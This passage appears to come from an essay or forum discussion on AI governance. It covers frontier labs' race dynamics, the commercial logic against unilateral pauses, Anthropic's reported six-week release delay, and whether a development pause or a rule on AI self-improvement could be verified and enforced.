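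Competition discourages waiting periods. Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) of a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives, and later described leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested why a worried company might continue anyway. If things have an 80% chance of going well when that company moves fast, but only 60% when a less careful rival does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The reasoning is sound given those numbers, but every company can believe that it is the careful one.

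Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei reports that rivals then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic has to stay near the front for this to work well, which also draws rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on news of a six-week delay. But that reflects only one day's trading, and a six-week delay costs far less than the slowdown Lifland wants.

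Another commenter asked whether outsiders could tell a real pause from the normal gap between training runs. Outsiders mostly can't, but evaluators working inside a company could see when it trains a model and how its researchers use it. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a rule about self-improvement is at least possible to enforce. Enforcing a rule against turning predictors into agents would mean watching everyone who uses a predictor.
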